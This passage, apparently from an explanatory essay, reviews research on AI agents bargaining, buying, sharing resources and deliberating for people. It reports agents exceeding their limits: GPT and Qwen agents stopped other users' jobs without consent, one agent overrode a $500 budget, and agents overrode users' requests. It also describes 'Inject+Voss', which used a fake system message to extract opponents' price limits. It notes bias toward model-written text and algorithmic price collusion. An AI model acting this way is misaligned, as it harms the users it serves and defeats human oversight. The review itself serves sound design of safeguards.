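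Random ordering gives each option an equal chance of coming first, but it doesn't remove a model's preference for model-written text, and it makes that preference harder to see. Laurito and colleagues give the example of a model that takes the first option 80% of the time, whoever wrote it, and chooses the model-written text nine times out of ten in the other 20%. With random ordering, it chooses the model-written text 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 90% = 58% of the time. An auditor who saw only the 58% would think the preference was mild.

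Showing the agent each pair in both orders is more informative. If its choice reverses, the firm knows that the agent has no stable preference, and software could then draw lots or ask a person. If 40% of choices reverse, asking every time would again wear approvers out with requests. Drawing lots is good enough for a box of nails, and the tenants can save their attention for choosing a roofer.

Developers may also be able to avoid creating the preference. Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, studied dense retrievers, which are search models that rank passages by how closely their numerical representations match that of a query. Such models can determine which roofers an agent hears about at all. Xion and Nejdl mixed human-written passages with versions that Llama 2 had rewritten, scored the search results separately for each source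 and computed

preference = (human score − model score) ÷ (human score + model score) × 100%

After its initial training, the retriever Contriever favoured human texts, scoring +19.9% on scientific claims and +17.7% on general questions. After further training on MS MARCO, a standard collection of search data, it favoured model-written texts, scoring −25.5% and −22.6%. Other retrievers started with mixed preferences, and this training consistently left them favouring model-written text. Training on model-written passages also produced a strong preference for them, while training on human-written passages from the same field had inconsistent effects. Developers therefore can't rely on human-written training text to remove the preference, but they can measure it at each stage to see which step introduces it. Chat models like those Laurito and colleagues tested are trained differently, so the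 cause there may be different.

### When agents think they are dealing with a person

An agent may also treat people differently because it believes they are people. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, tested this with a classic task from social psychology. They divided 64 simulated agents, all running on the small model GPT-4o-mini, into two arbitrary groups. Each agent then split points between two others by choosing one of 13 columns in a table. Column 7 gave both recipients the same number of points. Lower columns gave more to the first recipient and took more from the second. When the recipients came from different groups, the first was always from the agent's own group. In one version of the table, column 1 gave 19 points to the first recipient and took 14 from the second.

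When both recipients belonged to the same group, the agents chose close to column 7 on average. With one recipient from each group, the averages in the three versions of the table were 4.7, 4.2 and 2.8, so the agents favoured their own group based on a meaningless label. When Wang and colleagues then told the agents that everyone in the other group was human, the favouritism disappeared and the averages returned to between 6.7 and 7.0.

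The bias came back when the researchers tampered with the agents' stored profiles or memories so that they doubted whether any real people were involved. Changing memories had the stronger effect, lowering the average choice to 2.8 in one version of the table. A filter that replaced unverifiable identity claims before they entered the agents' stored records brought the choices back to nearly even, at 6.7 to 7.0.

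No people took part, and the points had no value to anyone. The agents' profiles cast them as schoolchildren, and in the first condition their groups were simply called A and B. The experiment therefore supports only a narrower claim than the paper's title suggests, which is that these agents favoured their own group, whatever it was, but made an exception for recipients they believed to be human.

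The exception is welcome, but it depends on a belief that agents often cannot check. On Moltbook, people could post as agents, and neither observers nor other agents could reliably tell. A tenant who writes her own messages through an app could lose the benefit of being human if the other side mistakes the app for a delegate.

### When people think they are dealing with an AI

People make the opposite distinction. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, had 2,234 Americans play an online bargaining game in groups of three. In each of ten rounds, the players divided 12 points, and any two of them could settle the division and leave the third with nothing. The points lost value over time, so everyone had a reason to agree quickly. Each player saw the other two labelled "Human" or "AI", but every player was a person and none knew their own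 label, so any difference in treatment came from the labels.

In groups with both labels, players labeled AI earned about 18% less per round than players labeled human, averaging £0.725 against £0.879. They were included in the final deal 83.5% of the time, compared with 88.2% for players labeled human. When a player labeled human faced one opponent with each label and the round ended in a two-player deal, the partner was the opponent labeled human 62.9% of the time.

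Being left out of agreements accounted for 29% of the loss to players labeled AI, and worse terms in the agreements they did join accounted for the other 71%. In their first proposals, players labeled human offered 3.33 points to an opponent labeled human and 2.39 to one labeled AI. The gap persisted even when all three players joined the same agreement. Godazgar and colleagues point out that a safeguard recording only who takes part would miss most of the loss.

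These results should worry people who use delegates. The gap was £0.160 in groups that read that the AI players were independent agents, and £0.148 in groups that read that the AI players might be acting for people. Players were hardly more lenient when a person stood to lose, although the study could not quite exclude a modest effect. A real agent might bargain well enough to make up the difference, but the experiment did not test this because its "AI" players were ordinary people. The gap was also nearly twice as large in groups with two "human" players as in groups with two "AI" players. The first few tenants to use delegates would therefore have the most to lose from their neighbours, and the last few who write their own bids and messages may have the most to lose from the agents.

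### Contributing to a common pot

The tenants also have to keep paying into the building's repair fund, where each of them deals with the whole group. Some of the earlier evidence on agents in such groups was encouraging. In *Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas* (Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2021), each member of a six-person group started with 40 units of money and could pay 0, 2 or 4 units into a common account in each of ten rounds. If the account reached 120, everyone kept what they had left. Otherwise, everyone had a 90% chance of losing it.

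When people played for themselves, 8 of 12 groups reached the target. When each person instead chose one of five simple programs to play for them, 13 of 15 groups reached it, as did 7 of 8 groups when people set the program's rules themselves. Domingos and colleagues suggest that committing in advance made participants think about the whole game and kept them from fearing betrayal in each round. With so few groups, chance could explain the difference.

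The improvement did not carry over to groups of three people and three of these programs. In the groups that failed, 80% of the people thought the humans had contributed more, but the programs had contributed slightly more. Most of those who had delegated said they would rather play for themselves next time, despite the better results.

Newer work suggests that people respond mainly to what the group does. Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, analysed 236 people who played in groups of three with a fourth, computer-controlled player. In each round, each player received 100 tokens and chose how many to put into a common pot, which was multiplied by 1.5 and divided equally. Each token put into the pot therefore returned only 0.375 tokens to the player who gave it, but 1.5 to the group as a whole. About half of the groups read that the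 fourth player was human, and the others that it was an AI. That player followed one of three strategies: always giving everything, always giving nothing, or matching the group's previous average.

How much people gave depended mostly on how much they and their group had given in the previous round. The label had no detectable effect, and an equivalence test put any effect below five tokens. People also behaved similarly under both labels in a one-off game afterwards, when deciding whether to cooperate with a single partner.

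These results are compatible with the bargaining experiment because players received different information in the two studies. Mutzner and colleagues showed players only the group's total, so nobody could reward or punish the AI in particular. In the bargaining game, players saw a label on each opponent and made each one a separate offer. A repair fund that reports only its total might protect tenants who pay through an agent from their neighbours' prejudice, but it would also hide who had stopped paying.

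### The road that agents avoid

In those games the agents followed simple rules or did not exist. Agents that run on the same language model bring a different problem to a shared resource, because they may all react to the same news in the same way. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, had twenty commuters choose between two identical roads every day for forty days. The journey took

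minutes = 20 + 80 × (share of commuters on that road)

so an even split gave everyone 60 minutes. Each morning, a message named the road that had been less crowded the day before and warned that many drivers were expected to switch to it.

Groups of twenty people who received this message stayed close to an even split and averaged about 62 minutes. Groups of twenty GPT-5.4-mini agents averaged about 96 minutes. Nearly all of these agents stayed on the crowded road, apparently expecting the others to leave it, so the warning prevented the switch it predicted. In groups of fifty, an agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by moving alone.

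Ezaki and colleagues then put people and agents together in 24 rooms, with 240 people and 240 agent seats in all.

| Agents among the 20 commuters | People's average | Agents' average | Room average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61.3 minutes | 61.2 minutes | 61.3 minutes |
| 10 | 57.2 minutes | 66.5 minutes | 61.9 minutes |
| 15 | 43.5 minutes | 80.2 minutes | 71.0 minutes |

The bottom row is close to what the formula gives if all fifteen agents take one road and all five people take the other, which is 80 minutes for the agents and 40 for the people. With fifteen agents in the room, people took the empty road 91% of the time without knowing why it was empty, and they mostly stayed after a fast journey and switched after a slow one. Their guesses about the share of agents were nearly the same in every kind of room, from 63% to 69%, when the true shares were 25%, 50% and 75%.

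People who chose for themselves therefore did very well, at the agents' expense. The agents had no commutes of their own, but if each had been driving for a client, the clients would have borne the 80 minutes. Ezaki and colleagues raise this possibility, which their experiment could not test. The group as a whole also did worse with fifteen agents than all-human groups did, though the people on the fast road had no reason to notice.

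How badly agents crowd together depends on the model. The same warning added only about three minutes to the average for Claude Haiku 4.5 and five for Gemini 3.5 Flash, though both also shifted away from the named road. GPT-6 Luna, with its default reasoning, crowded onto one road even without the warning. The mixed rooms used only one model, and the researchers completed some of them under rules they had changed after seeing early results.

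One simple remedy was to give agents different information. In all-agent groups of twenty, the average travel time was 95 minutes when every agent received the warning and 71 when every agent received only the previous day's travel times. It fell to 65 when five agents received the warning and the other fifteen received the travel times. A traffic service can arrange such a mixture if it knows which of its users are agents, but it would be giving some agents less useful advice than others, and the clients of those agents might reasonably object.

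### One agent each, or one for everyone

Unlike the road agents, the tenants' delegates can talk to one another. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) tested whether communication is enough when each agent serves a different user. They built 77 scenarios in four settings, each with a resource too scarce to satisfy everyone. In these settings, researchers shared an overnight computing budget, programmers shared a queue for getting their fixes into a release, urgent patients competed for places in a fully booked clinic, and friends shared a food order or a holiday booking. For every scenario, the study compared a team of agents, one per user and able to exchange messages, with a single coordinator that served all the users.

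The table shows results for two Claude models. For the budget and the release queue, it shows the percentage of the best achievable outcome that each model reached. For the clinic, it shows how often an urgent patient got an appointment in time and the patient who gave it up got a new one.

| Setting | Opus 5: one agent each | Opus 5: one for all | Sonnet 5: one agent each | Sonnet 5: one for all |
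|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 30% | 64% | 12% | 32% |
| Release queue | 81% | 92% | 78% | 93% |
| Clinic | 70.5% | 84.3% | 65.3% | 74.2% |

In each food order or booking, one user made a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator honoured these requests about twice as often as the teams did. Nine of these scenarios involved safety, including one with a user who had to eat early because of medication, and the teams also did worse on those.

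The causes varied. When agents shared a computing budget, many did nothing. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. Agents running on the GPT and Qwen models often stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent, between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher for the group, so a manager who looked only at the total would see no reason to stop it, though the users whose jobs were stopped or shrunk might.

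The shared orders failed partly because the agent that placed the order often had not seen the user's request. Someone had sent the request to that agent in 94–99% of runs, but because of how the system delivered messages, the agent had it in view when ordering in only 47–67%. The agent honoured the request 56–68% of the time when it had seen it and 19–36% of the time when it had not. In 65–77% of runs, at least one agent also overrode the request, for example by removing a dish the user had asked for.

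All the users were simulated, and the scenarios deliberately created scarcity. The results also depend on what the agents know to do. In the clinic, Paliskara and colleagues told every agent to insist on a same-day appointment, to act on information from relatives and to finish the booking before ending the call. Success rose to 95.3% for Opus 5 and 91.8% for Sonnet 5, above the coordinators. For the computing budget, teams of four and eight outperformed the coordinator when a lead agent ranked jobs by value, but teams of sixteen did not. Separate agents for each user can therefore work if somebody sets common procedures, but agents from different firms may have nobody who can set them.

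If one agent represented everyone sharing the roof, the tenants would get fewer crossed messages and probably a better deal overall. But that agent would have to decide whose wishes give way, and the building manager would most likely write its instructions. Paliskara and colleagues scored what the group achieved or whether one request survived, and did not examine whether users could challenge the coordinator's decisions. Tenants who give up their own agents would need some other way to challenge decisions.

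If the tenants keep their delegates, a small technical check would help. Paliskara and colleagues reran the shared orders that had failed, with software that blocked each order until the agent placing it had read all its messages. Opus 5 teams honoured the request in 73.1% of these reruns, compared with 45.5% of reruns without the check, and Sonnet 5 teams did so in 62.3%, compared with 30.3%. Allowing only one lead agent to place the order made almost no difference. For the roof, similar software could block the contract from being sent while any tenant's message is unread. More than a quarter of the Opus 5 reruns still failed with the check, so a tenant who cannot have workmen in her flat during a week of medical treatment should see the dates herself before anyone signs.

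## Delegates that bargain and buy for people

A delegate's deal has several stages, and a person has something different to decide at each one. A tenant who sees the dates before anyone signs has a say at only one stage. Suppose a tenant asks her agent to sell an old bicycle to help pay for the roof.

| Stage | What the agent does | What the tenant could decide |
|---|---|---|
| Interview | Asks what she wants to sell and for how much | What is for sale and her lowest price |
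| Instructions | Works from a brief based on her answers | Whether the brief is right, and which questions must come back to her |
| Search | Looks for buyers and picks some to deal with | Which offers are worth pursuing |
| Bargaining | Makes and answers offers | Whether to give way on price, date or condition |
| Agreement | Accepts the final terms | Whether to take the deal or refuse it |
| Payment | Transfers the bicycle and collects the money | Whether to complete the sale or cancel it |

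A user's early decisions shape more of the outcome than her later ones, but she makes them when she knows the least. By the agreement stage, she knows the exact terms but can only accept or reject them.

### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week in December 2025 when 69 of the company's San Francisco employees let AI agents trade their belongings. Volunteers gave almost all their input in an initial interview. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, spent less than ten minutes asking each of them what they would sell, what they might buy, at what prices, and what bargaining style they wanted. The answers went into the standing instructions for that person's agent. Each volunteer had $100 to spend.

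Software then called on the agents at random in a channel on Slack, the company's messaging system, where they used ordinary language to list items, make offers and close deals. The agents never consulted their owners during the bargaining or asked them to approve a deal.

Anthropic ran four such markets at once, with the same people and belongings. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. Participants did not know that the models differed or which market was real. After they completed a survey about all four results, Anthropic revealed that one of the all-Opus markets was real, and they met to exchange their goods.

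The agents in the real market made 186 deals from more than 500 listed items, for a total of just over $4,000. Of the participants, 46% said they would pay for an agent like this. The two mixed markets allowed a comparison between stronger and weaker agents.

| Measure | Result with Opus compared with Haiku |
|---|---|
| Deals per person | About 2 more |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher, though this could be chance |
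| Price of the same item when each model sold it once | $3.64 higher |
| Average fairness rating (4 is even) | 4.05, compared with 4.06 for Haiku |
| Satisfaction with a deal (1–7) | 0.2 points higher, though this could be chance |

The $3.64 comes from 44 items that an Opus agent sold in one mixed market and a Haiku agent sold in the other. In an analysis of all 782 deals in the four markets, Opus earned $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. Those are large differences when the median price was $12. The same buyer paid $65 for one seller's broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

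People's instructions made much less difference. Participants who asked for a tough negotiator sold their goods for about $6 more, but they had also set higher asking prices. Once Anthropic accounted for that, the gain fell to about $1, which could easily be chance. Buyers who asked for aggressive bargaining paid no less. The agents could follow instructions, though, and one acted like an exasperated cowboy throughout, as its owner had requested.

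Another agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had. Anthropic found it uncanny that Claude had modelled his taste so accurately from so little information. He could have prevented the mistake in seconds if the agent had asked him before agreeing to the purchase.

### Losses that people do not notice

Owners of the weaker agents did not seem to notice that they had done worse. In the mixed markets, 28 people were represented once by Haiku and once by Opus. When they ranked the results, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 preferred the Haiku result, a split that could be due to chance. They could compare the outcomes of all four markets, which no ordinary customer could do.

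This weakens the case for letting agents trade while people watch and step in when something goes wrong, because a person needs a reason to step in. The snowboard's owner would have had one as soon as he saw the item. The bike's owner would have seen a sale for $38, and unless that was below her minimum, she would have had no sign that she was missing $27. Approving the deal herself would not have helped much either. Anthropic found the loss only by running parallel markets and comparing them statistically.

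A firm with a better agent can also profit from many small losses by its customers. *The Art of the Automated Negotiation*, an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, reports that buyers with weaker agents paid around 2% more in simulated retail negotiations. At that rate, the tenants would pay an extra $2,400 for the $120,000 roof, or $60 each. Few tenants would notice $60, but a roofing firm with a strong agent could collect it from tenants in every building it worked on. Customers who do not notice a loss have no reason to switch to a better agent, so competition would do little to close the gap.

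The evidence that the stronger model got better deals is firmer than the evidence that people could not tell the difference. The fairness scale ran from 1, unfair to one party, to 7, unfair to the other. If the two ends stood for buyer and seller, someone who got bad deals both buying and selling could still give an average rating of 4. The satisfaction ratings avoid this problem, but only 52 people finished the survey, too few to rule out a modest difference. The mixed markets were also simulations, so deals such as the $38 bike sale were never carried out, and people may look harder at deals that cost them money.

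The participants were volunteers from an AI company who traded mostly cheap goods with colleagues and spent the company's money. Strangers or firms bargaining for profit could produce larger gaps. Anthropic says the lack of human involvement does not reflect "how we think agents should be deployed in the real world".

### What an agent knows about its owner

A longer interview might have prevented the duplicate snowboard purchase. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a more controlled follow-up published in September, measured how much an agent learns from a short interview. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, talked to Claude for about five minutes about their reading, and sent an agent to trade for a book they would enjoy. The French technology site Clubic reports that 201 people took part (*Les agents IA négocient à votre place*).

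Each participant also ranked ten books, and Anthropic compared this ranking with the agent's. The agent put about 27 of the 45 possible pairs (61%) in the same order as its owner, while guessing would get 22 or 23. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, but the agent still got roughly 18 pairs wrong. The company found that the market fell short mostly because agents lacked information about their owners, and less because of how they traded. This suggests that having agents ask their owners a question during trading could help more than making them better at haggling.

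Anthropic then re-ran every market dozens of times with different models and instructions. Clubic reports that half the agents were told to be "ruthless", while the other half also had to make sure everyone left with a book. The cooperative agents accepted a lower-ranked book twice as often. But ruthlessness raised an agent's score by only 0.02 points, compared with 0.12 for running on Opus instead of Haiku. The score relied on Claude's estimate of how each owner would rank the books, which only loosely matched what the owner wanted.

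### A tournament of instructions

A much larger experiment found that instructions can matter a lot. For *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues ran a competition in which people from more than 40 countries wrote prompts for negotiating agents. Entrants practised on the sale of a used lamp, then submitted a final prompt. The agents took part in more than 180,000 negotiations. Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* lists the three scenarios as the sale of a chair, a rental contract and a job offer.

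Warm agents did better on every main measure, including how often they reached a deal and how much value they got. Dominant agents were especially good at claiming value when they reached a deal. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes an agent called "The Art of the Deal", whose prompt told it to win by ruthless means. Other agents walked away from it so often that it struggled to claim much value. "Therapist 2.0" was told to build rapport and then use what it learned to get as much value as possible from the deal, and it did well. The overall winner, "NegoMate", worked out its goals and its walk-away point before each negotiation.

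The tournament's results may differ from Anthropic's because of who wrote the instructions. The tournament's entrants tested and refined their prompts to win, while Project Deal's participants mentioned a preference in an interview. People who know how to brief a negotiator may therefore benefit from doing so, even if a casual "drive a hard bargain" achieves little. But the tournament measured associations, so the people who wrote warm prompts may also have written better ones in other respects. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, adds that warmth may matter less when one side's alternatives are so poor that it can't walk away.

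"Inject+Voss", one of the best agents at claiming value, used prompt injection, a trick that would probably fail against a person. It sent its opponent a message that looked like a system instruction, asking for three offers from the opening one to the "best and final", and promising that Inject+Voss would not see the answer. Many language models follow instructions wherever they appear, so opponents revealed their limits. A tenant who tells her agent the most she will pay may in effect be telling the roofer too, and she would see only an ordinary deal close to her limit.

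An agent may also ignore its user's spending limit. Stanford HAI gives the example of a buyer who wanted to spend $500 on an iPhone. The agent negotiated the price down from about $1,000 and committed the buyer to $900.

### An arbiter that follows fixed rules

Both failures are possible because a language model holds the limit and can accept the price. *A Deterministic Arbiter for Transactions in an Agentic Marketplace* (2026), from the IT services company Cognizant, describes a marketplace in which the model does neither. Babak Hodjat, Cognizant's chief AI officer, built a demonstration in which agents can search and discuss, but an ordinary program called the arbiter sets the price.

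The buyer's side creates a mandate, an unalterable record of the requested product and a private spending ceiling. Neither side's agents may fill it in. The buyer's agents can consult sellers, but any prices they hear are only informational. When the buyer's agents ask the arbiter to open negotiations, each seller's software submits a sealed bid with the lowest price that seller will accept. The arbiter then either produces an offer or reports that no agreement is possible.

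The price comes from the Nash bargaining solution, which chooses the price that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains:

(U − price) × (price − S)

S is the seller's floor, and U is the buyer's ceiling or the catalogue price, whichever is lower. In Hodjat's example, a travel package has a catalogue price of $1,050, the seller's floor is $910 and the buyer's ceiling is $1,000, so U is $1,000. At a price of $940, the buyer gains $60 and the seller $30, and the product is 1,800. At $955 each gains $45, and the product reaches its maximum of 2,025. The best price is always halfway between the two limits:

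price = (1,000 + 910) ÷ 2 = $955

If the buyer's ceiling were $900, it would be below the seller's floor and there would be no deal.

The buyer still has to approve the purchase. In the example, she sets a ceiling and asks for a Christmas trip. The agents handle the request, and the arbiter returns three offers. She makes the binding choice, and the system places a hold on her money, confirms that the trip is available and issues a receipt only after she accepts an offer.

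The arbiter stops a stronger model from winning a better price by haggling, because the price depends only on the numbers the two sides give. But the buyer's own number now matters more. If she gives a ceiling of $1,000, she pays $955, and if she gives $1,050 or more, she pays $980 for the same trip. If she pretends that her ceiling is $930, she pays $920, but if she says $905, she gets nothing. Hodjat acknowledges that the rule does not guarantee honest bids and that prices can reveal private limits. For example, the buyer who paid $955 can work out the seller's floor as 2 × 955 − 1,000 = $910 and use it next time.

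Hodjat lists further limits. The formula covers price but may miss quality, timing, cancellation terms and risk. That is a serious gap when buying a roof, because the guarantee may be worth more than a small discount. Any change in requirements means a new deal. The arbiter could also become a bottleneck, and both sides would have to trust whoever ran it. The design is so far a demonstration, without results from real customers.

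### Approval, spending limits and cancellation

A deployer can keep a person involved near the end of a deal in three ways. It can require the buyer's approval, set a spending limit within which the agent buys freely, or allow a cancellation period during which the deal stands unless the person reverses it. Each would have affected the failures in this section differently.

| Case | Approval of each deal | Spending limit | Cancellation period |
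|---|---|---|---|
| A snowboard the buyer already owns | Catches it if he looks at the item | Misses it if the price is within the limit | Catches it if he looks in time |
| A $900 phone on a $500 budget | Catches it if the request shows the price | Catches it if software enforces the limit | Catches it if the buyer looks in time |
| A bike sold for $38 that could fetch $65 | Probably misses it | Catches it only if the owner had set a minimum above $38 | Catches it only if she finds a better price elsewhere |
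| Hundreds of small purchases | Wears the buyer out | Caps the total, but not what the agent buys | Works only if the buyer reads a summary |

Approving every deal is manageable when deals are few. Project Deal's real market had 186 deals with two parties each, so full approval would have taken 372 decisions, or about five per person for the week. Delay would have been more of a problem, since a seller who took a day to answer could have lost the buyer. Constant requests from an agent that orders groceries and spare parts all year would lead to approval fatigue.

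A spending limit avoids that because the person decides once, in advance. The payment software has to enforce it, because if the limit is only in the agent's instructions, a purchase like the $900 phone can happen again. The limit also needs to cover total spending as well as each purchase, since an agent could otherwise spend $50 a hundred times. Even then, it doesn't ensure that the person wants what the agent buys.

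Of the three methods, only a cancellation period both lets the agents move fast and gives the person time to compare the deal with others. However, the seller cannot count on the sale until the period ends and may charge more to make up for it. A roofer who has already ordered slates, for example, will want a short period or none. The method also treats silence as consent, so it gives less protection to people who don't check their messages. In Hodjat's design, it would fit naturally between the hold on the buyer's money and the final payment.

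The tenants could combine all three by capping what their agents spend on the roof, allowing a few days to cancel small supply purchases, and requiring approval for the contract, which is hard to undo. They still would not know that they had paid $2,400 too much. To see that, they would need a comparison alongside the approval request, such as the price of similar roofs on similar buildings, from a source other than the agent that made the deal.

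### The case for and against markets without people

Economists who study agents see a large benefit in removing people from most transactions. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues expect agents to dramatically cut transaction costs, the time and effort of finding and comparing options and agreeing on terms. In their account, users accept somewhat worse decisions in return for less effort. Hadfield and Koh (2025) reason in *An Economy of AI Agents* that agents checking prices everywhere would bring real markets closer to the textbook ideal, in which nobody can become better off without someone else becoming worse off. Vaccaro, quoted by Clubic, sees an opportunity for people who never had the time or money for a negotiator.

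This case depends on agents knowing what people want. Hadfield and Koh distinguish two kinds of harm when they don't. A person may get the wrong goods, as with the snowboard. If many agents make the same mistake, prices also stop reflecting what people want, and producers respond to it. Errors cancel only if each buyer is a small part of the market and the agents' errors are independent and not skewed in one direction.

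Agents that share a model are unlikely to meet that condition. In October 2026, the e-commerce company Shopify opened its catalogue of more than a billion products, and its checkout, to outside agents. Search Engine Journal's *3 AI Models Shopped Shopify’s Catalog* describes a test in which three Claude models each chose 50 times from the same 20 results for "coffee beans", with no information about the shopper. Claude Opus 5 picked a medium roast 48 times, calling it "the safest crowd-pleaser". Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5 favoured the dark roast with the most reviews. If a great many shoppers used Opus 5 and said nothing about taste, demand for medium roast would surge even though the drinkers had never asked for it. Models' preference for text written by other models would also push their choices in one direction. Asking each shopper "dark or medium?" would remove most of the error in the coffee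 example.

Buyers might sometimes benefit even when their agents misread what they want. Hadfield and Koh cite a model by Dai and Koh in which agents' distorted choices lower prices enough to leave consumers better off overall. In a model by Liang, by contrast, AI "clones" search an unlimited number of other clones for the best match, but each clone represents its owner slightly wrongly. When a good match depends on many qualities, people do better by meeting just two others in person than by relying on their clones.

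People have long known that it can help in bargaining to send a negotiator who cares less about reaching a deal, and they can set an AI agent's preferences much more freely than a human's. Hadfield and Koh warn of a "race to the bottom" that destroys the gains from trade. In Hodjat's trip, the buyer's ceiling is $90 above the seller's floor. If each side tells its agent to refuse anything less than $60 of that $90, there is no deal, although any price between $910 and $1,000 would have left both better off. Agents with such orders do lose deals, as the impasses in "The Art of the Deal" show. A person who could step in when the agents deadlock might settle for $45 of the $90.

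The opposite danger is that sellers' agents cooperate too well. In experiments, pricing algorithms have learned to keep prices above the competitive level without an agreement between their owners. Hadfield and Koh also cite evidence from German petrol stations after 2017. Having buyers approve each purchase offers little protection, since every seller's price would be high.

Some people may also get better agents than others. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) warn in *Virtual Agent Economies* that agents trading too fast for direct human oversight could create systemic economic risk and deepen inequality. They propose designing these markets deliberately, for example by using auctions to divide resources fairly, before one closely tied to the human economy emerges on its own. Price already limits access. Clubic reports that OpenAI offers its personal agents, which run on GPT-6 Astra,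 only to subscribers to two of its paid ChatGPT plans.

Agents will never know everything people want, so Hadfield and Koh ask when an agent should fill the gaps itself and when it should defer to people. Clubic, citing the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic has been asking law firms when an agent should return to its user during a negotiation and how much it should distrust the other side's agent. Anthropic has also studied having users sign a document that sets out the agent's task and the rules it must follow. That would make it easier to show that an agent had gone over budget, but a seller could sign such a document and still never learn that the bike her agent sold for $38 was worth $65.

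## Delegates that deliberate and vote for people

Bargaining with roofers still leaves the tenants to decide together whether to replace the roof at all and which of them should pay more. AI can play two roles in that decision. A mediator is an AI system that helps participants reach agreement. It could read what each tenant thinks and draft a plan for them to criticise and vote on. A delegate takes part in a tenant's place, so the tenant may not hear of the plan until after the vote. Researchers have tested mediators more thoroughly than delegates, and good results for mediators do not show that delegates would do as well.

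### A mediator for people who are present

The main experiment on mediators is *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024). It tested the Habermas Machine, which was built at Google DeepMind and named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. The machine works with groups of about five. Each person spends five minutes writing a private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many possible group statements, and a second predicts from each person's opinion how that person would rank them. The software counts the predicted rankings like ballots and shows the group the top drafts. The participants then rank these drafts themselves and criticise the winner, again in private, and the machine writes revised statements for a second vote. The process takes about 15 minutes per question.

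To compare the machine with people, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and picked one member of each at random to be the mediator. These mediators received training and a bonus for every statement the group preferred. Participants chose the machine's statement over the human mediator's 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words to the mediators' 105, but participants still agreed with them more strongly after the researchers accounted for length. The human mediators were amateurs, so a skilled professional might have done better.

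The machine also left groups less divided. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the shares of a group on each side of a question, so a group split 80 to 20 scores 60 points. Across 1,692 people, agreement rose by about eight points. In the first of three sets of groups, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Agreement did not change among 372 other people who only read and rated one another's opinions.

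Opinions converged to a similar degree in the rounds where the group preferred the human mediator's statement, so the agreement may come from consulting each person privately rather than from the AI. People also get much less from reading opinions than from talking. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) found that live discussion narrowed the range of opinion in groups in every condition, and most among people who had first thought the question through with an AI.

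The machine gave minority opinions extra weight only after participants had criticised its first statements. Minorities made up 29% of the groups on average, and the first statements gave their opinions a weight of 0.29. After the criticisms, the weight rose to 0.36, probably because people who had lost out in the first draft objected to it. Tessler and colleagues obtained similar results with 200 people who matched the UK population, and on five of nine questions opinion in different groups moved in the same direction. However, the machine does not check facts, so a badly informed group may get a badly informed statement.

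A follow-up paper, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), relates the machine to political scientist James Fishkin's trilemma, which holds that it is hard to include many people, count them equally and have them think carefully all at once. A mediator could in principle read a thousand opinions, but each person still has to write, read and vote. Forty busy tenants with a dozen questions a year may not manage three hours each. Delegates remove that burden, but the tenants no longer deliberate themselves.

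### What counts as a faithful delegate

Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, proposed a formal standard. A delegate represents a person well if the group reaches an outcome equivalent to the one it would have reached with that person present. In simplified form, the shortfall is

gap = largest difference between (expected value of the outcome with the people) and (expected value of the outcome with their delegates)

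The designer looks for the largest gap across all the decision procedures and ways of valuing outcomes that the delegate has to handle. A gap of zero means perfect representation.

Jarrett and colleagues considered a simpler standard, that the delegate must behave exactly as the person would, and found two faults in it. It is stricter than necessary, because a delegate can get a tenant the roof she wants without copying her spelling or jokes. A delegate that imitates her closely but makes a small error at each step may also fail her, because the errors can build up as other participants respond to them.

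Judging delegates by outcomes also has a drawback. Suppose the tenants' delegates vote 25 to 15 for a new roof, but one delegate in the majority should have voted against it. The correct count is 24 to 16, so the roof goes ahead either way and the delegate meets the standard on this vote. Its tenant could still fairly complain that it cast her vote for the wrong side.

Jarrett and colleagues tried the idea on data from the Habermas Machine. They trained language models on the writing of 1,828 participants to produce the criticism a given person would make of a draft, then tested them on 462 people whose writing was not in the training data. One participant had written in favor of a wealth tax, but not one so severe that rich people would leave the country. For this person, the smaller trained model generated only agreement with the draft and praise for its nuance, while the larger one generated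 agreement along with the concern about rich people leaving.

When the researchers substituted criticisms from untrained models, the final statements suited the participants noticeably less well, while criticisms from trained models caused little or no loss. But when they replaced only one person's criticism, another model rated the final statements about equally close to the original, whichever delegate had written the criticism. Jarrett and colleagues suspect that the mediator was ignoring unusual criticisms. If so, a delegate for someone with an unusual view could score well because the group would have ignored that person too.

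The scores for how well the statements suited people came from a model that predicts agreement, and Jarrett and colleagues say human endorsement would be a firmer test. They built their delegates to simulate group decisions and did not propose them as a substitute for human accountability.

### How Habermolt works

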